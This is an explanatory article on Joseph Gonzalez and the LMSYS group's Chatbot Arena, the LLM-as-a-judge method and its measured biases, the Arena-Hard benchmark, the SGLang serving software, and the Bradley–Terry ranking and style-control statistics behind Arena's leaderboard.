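# Joseph Gonzalez, LMSYS and the spread of Arena rankings and LLM judges

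## Gonzalez, his students and the LMSYS group

Joseph E. Gonzalez is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2023, students at Berkeley and collaborators at four other universities formed LMSYS, short for Large Model Systems, with Gonzalez as one of its advisers. The group released two tools for comparing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One is a public website, first called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The other is a method, LLM-as-a-judge, in which one language model grades the answers of other models. Crediting both tools to Gonzalez's students is only partly accurate.

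### The problem of grading a chatbot

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Multiple choice is the easiest kind to run. The model picks a letter, a short program compares it with an answer key, and the score is the percentage correct. The test costs little, and anyone can repeat it.

By early 2023 people were using chatbots for work that has no answer key. Wei-Lin Chiang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and a member of LMSYS, used emails as an example in a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *In the Arena*: "there's no ground truth. How do you score them?" He said people struggle to give a single answer an absolute mark and find it easier to say which of two answers is better. His colleague Anastasios Angelopoulos, a statistician, said in the same interview that a multiple-choice answer key still works for a new model because the possible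 answers stay the same. But a model that writes freely produces new text each time, and nobody can label all of it in advance. Angelopoulos granted that a fixed test can measure something narrow, such as knowledge of historical facts, and that one could build fifty such tests, but he did not see a way to combine them into a measure of a model's overall ability.

Testing chatbots also posed practical problems. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the group's first chatbot, said the best chatbots could already answer the questions Stanford researchers had used to test their own model, Alpaca, so human readers could hardly tell the answers apart. New question sets were expensive to write. Test questions also leak into the text that models train on, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the questions before.

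### Gonzalez before LMSYS

Gonzalez's background is in machine learning systems, the field concerned with training and running models quickly, often on many computers at once. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Gonzalez, 2021), he earned a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2012 with a thesis on parallel algorithms for probabilistic reasoning, became a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley in 2013 and joined the faculty there in 2016. He co-founded Turi, a company that grew out of his thesis and that Apple bought, and created GraphX, a tool for analysing networks that became part of the data-processing system Apache Spark. His stated research interests range from data systems and compilers to robotics and autonomous driving, but do not include evaluating language models.

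AI Council's conference biography, *Joseph Gonzalez*, lists him as co-founder and head of AI at RunLLM, which makes an AI support engineer, and as co-director of Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, which researches cloud computing and AI systems.

Alpa, a 2022 system for splitting the training of one large model across many machines, helps to explain where LMSYS came from. Its first author was Lianmin Zheng, a Berkeley doctoral student, and its last three were Eric Xing, Gonzalez and Ion Stoica, another Berkeley professor. The Vicuna announcement lists nine students and three advisers, and four of those students and all three advisers were among Alpa's twelve authors. So the people who changed how the field evaluates chatbots were largely an existing systems team that had built a chatbot and needed a way to show it was good.

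### Vicuna and the founding of LMSYS

LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March 2023. The team started from Meta's language model LLaMA and trained it further on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to the sharing site ShareGPT. Training took one day on eight high-end graphics processors. The larger version, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cost about $300 to train.

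To compare Vicuna with its rivals, the team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write test questions in eight categories, such as role play, coding and back-of-the-envelope estimation. They kept ten questions per category and collected answers from five chatbots. For each question they pasted Vicuna's answer and a rival's answer into a single prompt and asked GPT-4 to rate both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Then they added up the 80 ratings:

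| Rival | Rival's total (of 800) | Vicuna's total (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The headline claim that Vicuna had reached "90%" of ChatGPT's quality comes from the last row, where Vicuna's 638 is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS put an asterisk on the figure and rightly described the test as "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna's total was 704 when it was compared with Alpaca and 638 when it was compared with ChatGPT. That 66-point difference is larger than the 55 points separating Vicuna from ChatGPT. GPT-4 was not measuring quality on a fixed scale, so a percentage of ChatGPT's score does not mean much. The order of the models is easier to believe, because GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA and to Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions. The team also noticed that GPT-4 judged coding and mathematics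 badly. Within months, they followed up with a formal study of model judges and a new question set, MT-Bench.

The students were partly motivated by rivalry with Stanford. *In The Arena*, a profile of Arena's founders for the investment firm Felicis, quotes Chiang telling Quinn that they wanted to show "basically that Berkeley is better than Stanford". He laughed as he said it, and also called the whole thing a weekend project.

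Arena grew out of the Vicuna demonstration site. By Chiang's account to Latent Space, the team first added other models to the site, then a page for viewing two models side by side, and then hid the models' names and let visitors vote, so that the community would decide which was better and the students would not have to argue for their own. They launched the leaderboard in early May 2023 and had 30,000 votes within a month, according to Quinn. Then the numbers fell. Angelopoulos, who by his own account joined "a couple months in" to handle the statistics, recalled a stretch when the project did not look promising. (Quinn's profile opens by crediting Chiang and Angelopoulos jointly with creating the site. Angelopoulos's own version is the more modest one, and fits the rest of the record better.)

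LMSYS was informal for its first year and a half, and Latent Space's hosts described it as a student club. By its own account, LMSYS began in 2023 as a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and incorporated as a non-profit in September 2024. Arena moved to its own website that month, and its leaders turned it into a company in April 2025. LMSYS now lists Arena as a "graduated" project, and its main remaining project is SGLang, software for running language models fast.

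### Who advised whom

Gonzalez influenced the project by advising the people who did the work, co-writing papers, providing a laboratory and arguing for the idea in public, but he did much more of some of these than others.

Gonzalez's advising is easiest to document. He and Stoica advised Zheng, one of the two contacts for Vicuna and a co-first author of the main Arena paper, according to Zheng's Linux Foundation speaker biography, which also lists Zheng as a co-founder of LMSYS. After Berkeley, Zheng led the team that runs the Grok models at Elon Musk's company xAI. The conference programme from SGLang (2026) lists him at Meta, in a unit it calls TBD.

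Lisa Dunlap has the closest formal tie to Gonzalez. He chaired the committee for her dissertation, *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), completed in May 2026, and they were publishing together by 2021. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses, gives Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher, as her other adviser. Dunlap studied what makes people prefer one model's answers to another's. She contributed to Arena's open-source project, but she arrived after the founding and is not named on the Vicuna announcement or the main Arena paper.

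The other three, Chiang, Sheng and Angelopoulos, do not appear to have been Gonzalez's students. Chiang lists only Stoica as his adviser in his CV, and Quinn's profile agrees. Berkeley students with two advisers commonly name both, as Zheng does, so Gonzalez was probably not Chiang's adviser. Ying Sheng was a doctoral student at Stanford. She worked on Vicuna, Arena and SGLang, and is now chief executive of RadixArk, which she founded with Banghua Zhu, who also co-wrote the Arena paper. Angelopoulos was a student of the Berkeley statistician Michael I. Jordan, who introduced him to Chiang and Stoica.

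Angelopoulos is now chief executive of Arena, Chiang is chief technology officer, and Stoica is chairman. *Ion Stoica*, a speaker biography from the AI Conference, lists LMArena, the company's earlier name, among the four companies Stoica has co-founded. Gonzalez has no such role on record. Quinn's profile is detailed enough to mention the founders' hot-pot dinners and describes Stoica's guidance at length, but it never mentions Gonzalez. This omission is decent evidence about who built the business but poor evidence about who helped in 2023, because an investor's profile of a company will favour the people who run it.

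### The papers and the laboratory

Gonzalez is an author of the founding work. The 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues lists him tenth of eleven, just before Stoica. He is also second to last on the 2023 paper on model judges and MT-Bench, and on the earlier Alpa paper. In computer science, the last places usually go to the professors who supervised or funded the work, and the first to the people who did most of it. His position fits a senior adviser, but it doesn't show whether he shaped the idea of anonymous voting or only read a draft.

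LMArena's open-source project page lists Gonzalez as an adviser, along with Stoica, Darrell and Hao Zhang, who had been on the Vicuna team. It names Chiang and Angelopoulos as leads, followed by fifteen contributors, including Zheng, Sheng and Dunlap. AI Council's biography describes Gonzalez as leading LMSYS, but speaker biographies tend to overstate people's roles. "Advised" is the safer word, because Zheng claims to have co-founded the group and the project lists leads and advisers separately.

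The Sky Computing Lab may have mattered more than the individual researchers named on the papers. LMArena credits the site to researchers from the lab, which a consortium of companies sponsors and of which Gonzalez was a founding member. LMSYS trained Vicuna with SkyPilot, a program from the lab that Chiang had earlier helped to build. It moves computing jobs between cloud providers to find cheap machines, including "spot" machines, which a provider rents at a discount and can take back at any time. SkyPilot restarted the training whenever that happened. LMSYS estimated that using spot machines this way cut the cost of training the larger model from about $1,000 to $300, and it used the same tool to keep the public demonstration running cheaply. Running a free public website that serves several large models is mostly a systems engineering problem, and students elsewhere with the same idea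 about voting might well have failed to keep one online.

It is harder to say how much of that is due to Gonzalez in particular, because Stoica contributed at least as much in nearly every area where Gonzalez did. AI Council lists Gonzalez as the lab's co-director, while The AI Conference lists Stoica as its director. Stoica was also Chiang's adviser, Zheng's other adviser and later Arena's chairman.

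### What Gonzalez has said about evaluation

Gonzalez is often connected with Arena, but his public record on how to evaluate models is thin. The main item is *Evaluating LLMs with Chatbot Arena and Joseph E. Gonzalez* (Biewald, 2024), an hour-long podcast interview of 17 December 2024. Lukas Biewald hosts the podcast for Weights & Biases, which sells tools to machine learning engineers. According to the show notes, the two discussed "vibes-based" evaluation, which covers the style and tone of a model's answers as well as their accuracy, and how Arena had become a community-run benchmark.

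The notes also mention using human preferences to improve models. This is close to training models to please voters, a practice that critics of the leaderboard later attacked. But the notes are the programme's summary and do not quote him on the subject, so it is unclear from them whether he was recommending the practice, warning about it or just describing it.

In 2025 Gonzalez spoke and wrote mostly about other subjects. The abstract of his talk in Data Council's *Technical Talks* concerns compound AI systems, which combine several models with specialised tools, and uses RunLLM's product as the example. In August and September, Sreekanti and Gonzalez (2025) wrote in the newsletter *The AI Frontier* about the AI market, the glut of AI products and why Slack is the future of "agentic work". None of the eight headlines from those weeks mentions Arena or benchmarks. The closest to the topic,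 "Does AI quality matter?", is by Vikram Sreekanti alone. Headlines are weak evidence of what the posts contain, but Gonzalez does not seem to have been campaigning for a method of evaluation.

The firmest recent statement from Gonzalez's group is Dunlap's. In the abstract of her dissertation, she writes that "evaluation has become the bottleneck" in building models, and that developers are now limited more by their ability to measure and understand what a model does than by its capability. Gonzalez chaired the committee that approved the dissertation, so he took this view seriously, though it is not necessarily his own.

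## Language models as judges, and the software that runs them

LMSYS had used GPT-4 to grade Vicuna without checking whether GPT-4's preferences matched people's. A few months later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues checked this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by having people and language models grade the same answers. The models they tested are long out of date, so their percentages are only of historical interest, but evaluators still use the procedures.

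### Three forms of grading

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to either kind of prompt, which helps when the question has a right answer.

Pairwise comparison picks up smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for 6 models to 4,950 for 100. Single-answer grading needs only one call per answer, though its scores are less stable and may shift with a different judge.

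The team wrote a new question set, MT-Bench, for the study. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, role play, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

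The study includes the full text of one pairwise judgment, on an open-ended question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna each answered with a list of tips. The prompt told GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, explain itself briefly and then give its verdict as a single letter. GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's answer when it came first, calling it more detailed and noting that it covered dress code and language. When the researchers swapped the answers and called GPT-4 again, it chose Vicuna's, which it now described as more detailed and wider in range, with advice on titles and eye contact.

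Under the study's rule, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, so this comparison counted as a tie. GPT-4's prompt had included an instruction not to let the order influence its decision. Either explanation would have looked convincing to someone who saw only one of them, which is a reason not to treat a judge's explanation as evidence that its verdict is sound.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

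For the main test, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. The paper's headline result is that GPT-4 agreed with these experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. That figure leaves out ties. These are the results for the first question of each pair:

| Judges compared | Agreement with ties counted | Agreement with ties left out |
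|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and an expert | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer) and an expert | 60% | 85% |
| Two experts | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

Leaving out ties removes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4's pairwise verdicts and an expert's, or more than a third. The researchers record a tie whenever GPT-4 changes its verdict after the two answers swap places, so the 85% agreement rate excludes all of those cases.

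In a sample of 3,000 Arena votes, GPT-4's judgment matched the voter's 64% of the time with ties counted and 87% without them. The judgment of Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, matched it 53% and 84% of the time, respectively. Leaving out ties shrinks the gap between the two models from 11 points to 3, even though Claude-v1 was a far less consistent judge.

The comparison with human agreement also needs care. Suppose three experts vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of experts agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two experts out of three. So a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues therefore worked out how often individual experts agreed with the majority: 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% is close to that ceiling, and its 66% is well short. (The ceiling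 is probably somewhat too high, since each expert's own vote seems to count towards the majority.)

GPT-4 also agreed with people more often when the two models were further apart in quality, from about 70% of the time for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for a graduate student when one chat answer was clearly better. It is weaker evidence for close contests, which are the ones a leaderboard is most needed to settle.

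The team trained one small Vicuna model on 3,000 selected conversations and another on the full set, which had about 77 times as much text. GPT-4 gave them almost the same average score on MT-Bench, 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10, but they scored 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers concluded that a little good data can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly without teaching it much else, and they recommended using both kinds of test.

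### Biases and remedies

The researchers tested the judges for several faults. For position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each first question twice, then showed each judge the two similar answers in both orders. For bias towards length, they took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and pasted the reworded items above the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

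| Judge | Same verdict after a swap | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |

The swap test was deliberately hard, since it used two answers from the same model, and often neither is clearly better. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it kept its verdict 98.8% of the time when the order was swapped. Consistency also varied by subject, from 36% on humanities questions to 86% on mathematics and coding.

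Calling the judge twice doubles the cost and turns verdicts affected by position bias into ties, without removing the bias itself. The team also tried putting three sample judgments in the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. But each call then cost four times as much and agreement with people hardly changed, so they left the examples out.

A language model could judge mathematics answers consistently and still be wrong. In one problem, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 solved this correctly when asked directly. But when it judged two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295 and called the second answer correct.

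Across ten such questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the errors to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut them to 3. GPT-4 had written the reference, so it could solve most of these problems and had been misled by the answers it was judging. Twenty judgments is a tiny sample, but the improvement is large and requires only one extra call per problem.

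The researchers considered their data too limited to determine whether language models favour their own answers when acting as judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

### Whether LMSYS invented the method

LMSYS did not invent the method or claim to. Zheng and colleagues say that their own Vicuna post and other "concurrent or follow-up work" had already tried it, and they cite ten examples. These include OpenAI's Evals, a framework for testing models; *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which appeared in March 2023, the same month as Vicuna; and *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, by Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee. Researchers had also begun to study bias, and the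 list includes Wang and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*.

The list mixes parallel work with follow-ups, so it doesn't show who was first. The idea was fairly obvious, and several teams had it within weeks of GPT-4's release. LMSYS named the method, systematically compared it with thousands of human votes, and publicly released the questions and votes for others to reuse. It is fair to credit LMSYS with naming and validating the method, but not with inventing it.

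### Arena-Hard and the spread of model judges

MT-Bench soon became too easy. In a comparison of 20 leading models from April 2024, its scores separated only 22.6% of the possible pairs with confidence. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder replacement, Arena-Hard. All eight authors were at Berkeley, with Dunlap listed fourth and Gonzalez again second to last.

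The team started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Arena and removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English. Software sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and a need for specialist knowledge, and gave it one point for each quality it had. This scoring cost about $500. The team dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5. From the roughly 500 remaining topics, they picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500 prompts.

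To test a model, the judge compares the model's 500 answers with those of a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. For each question, the judge writes its own answer first and then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, making 1,000 judgments at a cost of about $20 per model. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that Arena also uses, turns the judgments into a ranking. Arena-Hard could separate 87.4% of the same model pairs.

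The abstract reports a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. That figure compares the two rankings after style control, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting, and it uses only Arena's harder English prompts. Against Arena's ordinary English ranking, the correlation was 93.2%. Even that is less impressive than it sounds, because MT-Bench reached 89.9% while failing to separate most of the models. The 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2, so a test could put them roughly in order without being able to rank the top few.

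The result also depended heavily on the judge. With the same 500 prompts, the correlation was 95.2% when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama 3. Li and colleagues found some sign of self-preference, a question the 2023 study had left open. GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did, and Anthropic's lower. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini reduced this effect and raised the correlation to 96.5%.

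They also tried to inflate a score by asking Llama 3.1 for more detailed answers, which raised it from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7, so asking for detail no longer helped. They conclude that nobody can game the corrected score through length or formatting. Other methods, such as training on Arena data, could still inflate it.

Laboratories cited the test in their own announcements. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had won 92.3% of its Arena-Hard comparisons. By 2026 researchers were also asking whether models could judge scientific work. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can spot a flawed research plan before anyone spends money on it. It uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' scores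 for soundness.

### Where judges fail now

Anthropic has a practical reason to care how well models judge ideas, because automated safety research would need some way to choose between them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals written by a Claude model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs where the researchers were strongly confident in their preference and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points.

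Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the models, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test cannot rank the models. The estimated agreement for a human researcher was 77%. That estimate assumes that a different person scores each proposal in a pair. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

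The gap is still striking, since the benchmark had already excluded pairs that were close calls. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of a cause, which is that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. The researchers think future models could close the gap.

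TASTE and the 2023 study together suggest that a judge's reliability depends at least as much on the task as on how advanced the judge is. GPT-4 did well at judging chat answers, where relevance and clarity matter a lot. Predicting whether a research plan will work is a different skill, and a high score for judging chat answers is poor evidence of it.

### SGLang and the cost of grading

Arena-Hard needs 1,000 judgments per model, and most of the text in the judging prompts repeats. SGLang, LMSYS's software for running models, saves work by processing repeated text only once.

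Before a model writes anything, it processes the prompt and stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache. The results for each word depend only on the text up to that point, so two prompts with the same opening have the same results until they diverge. Most earlier systems discarded the cache after each request. SGLang's RadixAttention technique keeps it in a tree whose branches are stretches of text.

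Suppose a judge compares 100 models' answers with one baseline answer. The instructions, question and baseline answer come first and stay the same, so SGLang processes them once and starts each later judgment at the new answer. If the two answers are swapped, the new answer comes before the baseline, and SGLang can reuse only the instructions and question. When memory fills up, SGLang first deletes the least recently used endings of stored prompts, so shared openings last longest. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a modification that also reuses text after the point where two prompts diverge.

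*SGLang* (2023) reports up to 6.4 times the throughput of existing systems on a range of tasks that included judging by language models. Reusing cached prompt text speeds up reading the prompt but not writing the reply, so chats with long replies showed almost no gain. On Arena, 74.1% of the prompt text for one Vicuna model was already in SGLang's cache, which cut the wait for the first word by a factor of 1.7.

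Sheng and Zhu's company, RadixArk, launched in May 2026 with $100 million in funding at a $400 million valuation. The company names Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI among SGLang's users, and SGLang runs on more than 400,000 graphics processors, according to its documentation. Most of that work is unrelated to grading. In the Red Hat guide *vLLM vs. SGLang*, Clyburn (2026) treats vLLM as the main alternative. Gonzalez, Zheng and Sheng also co-wrote the vLLM paper.

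## How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena's main ranking still comes from people voting on answers to their own questions, although model judges are a cheap substitute for human opinion.

### One battle

A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it by naming the model or its maker. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a keyword filter that removes those conversations from the data.

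Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare answers rather than score them, because it would be hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply the same marking scheme. However, a vote shows only which answer someone preferred, not by how much.

### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

Arena first ranked models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. After each game, Elo moves points from the loser to the winner, and more points if the result was a surprise. Recent games therefore count for more, and the same results in a different order produce different ratings. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so there is no reason to give its latest battles extra weight.

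The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses all the votes at once. It looks for the set of strengths, one per model, that best predicts the whole record of wins and losses. Chiang and colleagues switched to it because it gives better statistical estimates. On Arena's chess-like scale, the formula is:

Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Suppose A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400. B's score minus A's is −100. Dividing that by 400 gives −0.25, and 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56. Adding 1 gives 1.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64 of every 100 battles with B that have a winner. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, because only the gap between two scores matters.

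On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models, ranked from 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points. The formula gives these expected results against some of the others:

| Opponent | Score | Leader's expected wins per 100 decided battles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (8th) | 1,502 | 54 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 55 |
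| Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model | 1,305 | 78 |

Someone who switched from the eighth-ranked model to the first would hardly notice the difference in an ordinary chat. Even the small IBM model should win about one battle in five.

The gaps are narrow partly because many prompts are too easy to separate the models. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a language model judge GPT-4's answers against those of the weaker Llama 2. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. An Arena score averages over whatever visitors ask, so a different mix of questions could change the gaps and perhaps the order.

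### Margins of error and shared ranks

Each score is an estimate, and it becomes more precise as votes come in. A slightly different snapshot of the table from Arena includes the margins of error and the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold:

| Listed position | Score | Votes | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
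| 4 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 24 | 1,485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

The fourth-place model's true score could be as high as 1,513. The top two models are above that even at the bottom of their ranges (1,516 and 1,517), but the third model's range goes down to 1,505 and overlaps with the fourth's. Only two models are clearly better than the fourth, so the best rank it could hold is third.

Chiang and colleagues reported this best case as a model's rank in their 2024 paper. It often produced ties, and five models shared sixth place in August 2024. The rule makes it unlikely that a model ranks lower than it should, but it favors models with few votes, because their ranges are wide. The model listed 24th above would rank ninth under this rule.

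Rankings also need wider margins than single scores. If each of 427 ranges had a 95% chance of containing the true score, about 21 would be wrong, and any of those could make the ranking wrong. The paper therefore uses wider ranges that should all contain the true scores at the same time.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one number can sum up a model's strength, which is not quite true when one model is better at code and another at poetry. Chiang and colleagues calculate the margins of error so that they stay valid even if the assumption fails. The margins then describe the uncertainty in the best single-number summary, but that summary may still predict a particular pairing badly.

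### Choosing which models meet

Arena collects more votes between close rivals than purely random pairing would, because those votes are much harder to predict. When a strong model meets a very weak one, the result is nearly certain and another vote adds little information.

The sampling rule in the 2024 paper estimates how much one more vote would shrink the margin of error for each pair of models, then picks pairs in proportion to that gain. If two pairs are equally noisy but one has 100 votes and the other 10,000, the rule picks the first about 1,000 times as often. To keep this uneven sampling from distorting the scores, the calculation gives less weight to votes from pairs that the site shows more often.

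In a simulation based on past votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this pairing rule to estimate win rates between pairs of models to a set precision. It needed only 5% more to estimate the scores shown on the leaderboard, so Arena's precision comes mostly from the number of people who vote.

### What the 2024 paper tested, and what was new

By January 2024 Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, on more than 50 models. Chiang and colleagues wanted to know whether those votes were any good. They took 160 battles from each of two pairings and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. This is how often the judgments agreed:

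| Pairing | Voter and expert 1 | Voter and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The paper concludes that the votes are of decent quality. But in both pairings, the experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo 82.5% to 89.4% of the time. Excluding ties, someone who always picked GPT-4 Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with each expert more often than the voters did, in all four comparisons. The test shows that the crowd can tell a much better model from a worse one, but it is weak evidence that individual votes are careful, and it did not include closely matched models.

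If careless users sometimes vote at random, every win rate moves towards 50% and the gaps between models shrink, but their order stays the same. Deliberate or repetitive abuse is a bigger problem. The paper tested a detector that flags users whose votes differ too much from past votes on the same pairs. At its stricter setting, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, but missed 12 of the 25 abnormal users in the test.

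Most parts of Arena's method had been proposed or used before. In 2021, the Dynabench project proposed live benchmarks for older kinds of language task, with people writing new test questions. Anthropic researchers used Elo ratings for language models in 2022. Companies had also collected human preferences on a large scale. Anthropic's public dataset had about 339,000 conversations, more than Arena's, but they came from only 143 people.

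LMSYS added a public site where anyone could ask a question and compare models from competing companies. Chiang and colleagues call it the first large-scale, crowdsourced, live evaluation platform for language models, which seems fair. Running the site was more novel than the statistics it used.

### Preference is not correctness

The experts in the 2024 study disagreed with each other on 10% to 20% of battles, mostly because some prompts had no right answer. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. A confident wrong answer can therefore win a battle, and if one model writes such answers more often than other models, collecting more votes will not remove its advantage.

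On a poster for the paper, Chiang and colleagues called "human satisfaction" the ultimate measure of a model, but Arena measures only which of two answers a visitor preferred. They expected those visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and said that their study covered helpfulness but not safety. A relative score also can't show whether either answer was good. In a study of questions about images, part of Dunlap's dissertation, voters rejected both answers more often on coding and homework problems than on captions or humour. The scores might not change if voters became harder to please, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports they have.

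### Style control

By August 2024 some rankings looked odd. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked well above Claude 3 Opus, which many users thought was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether the length and formatting of the models' answers were responsible.

The ordinary calculation predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. Style control adds four terms to the same regression, for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length term accounts for that advantage, and the models' estimated strengths no longer include it.

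LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total for both answers, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) count as nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 count as very different. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, being one standard deviation longer was worth about 43 points, more than the gap between first and 15th place in the November 2026 table.

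These were some of the changes in overall rank:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style didn't explain everything, and ChatGPT-4o stayed first throughout.

The idea came partly from work on model judges. A few months earlier, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had estimated which answer a judge would prefer if both were the same length. The correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended style control to emojis and emotional tone after its authors noticed that newer models were writing more expressively.

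Style control can also remove too much. An answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better, and the regression cannot separate the effect of its length from the effect of its quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials. A corrected score is better evidence of substance than a raw one, but it corrects only for the features included in the regression.

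### VibeCheck

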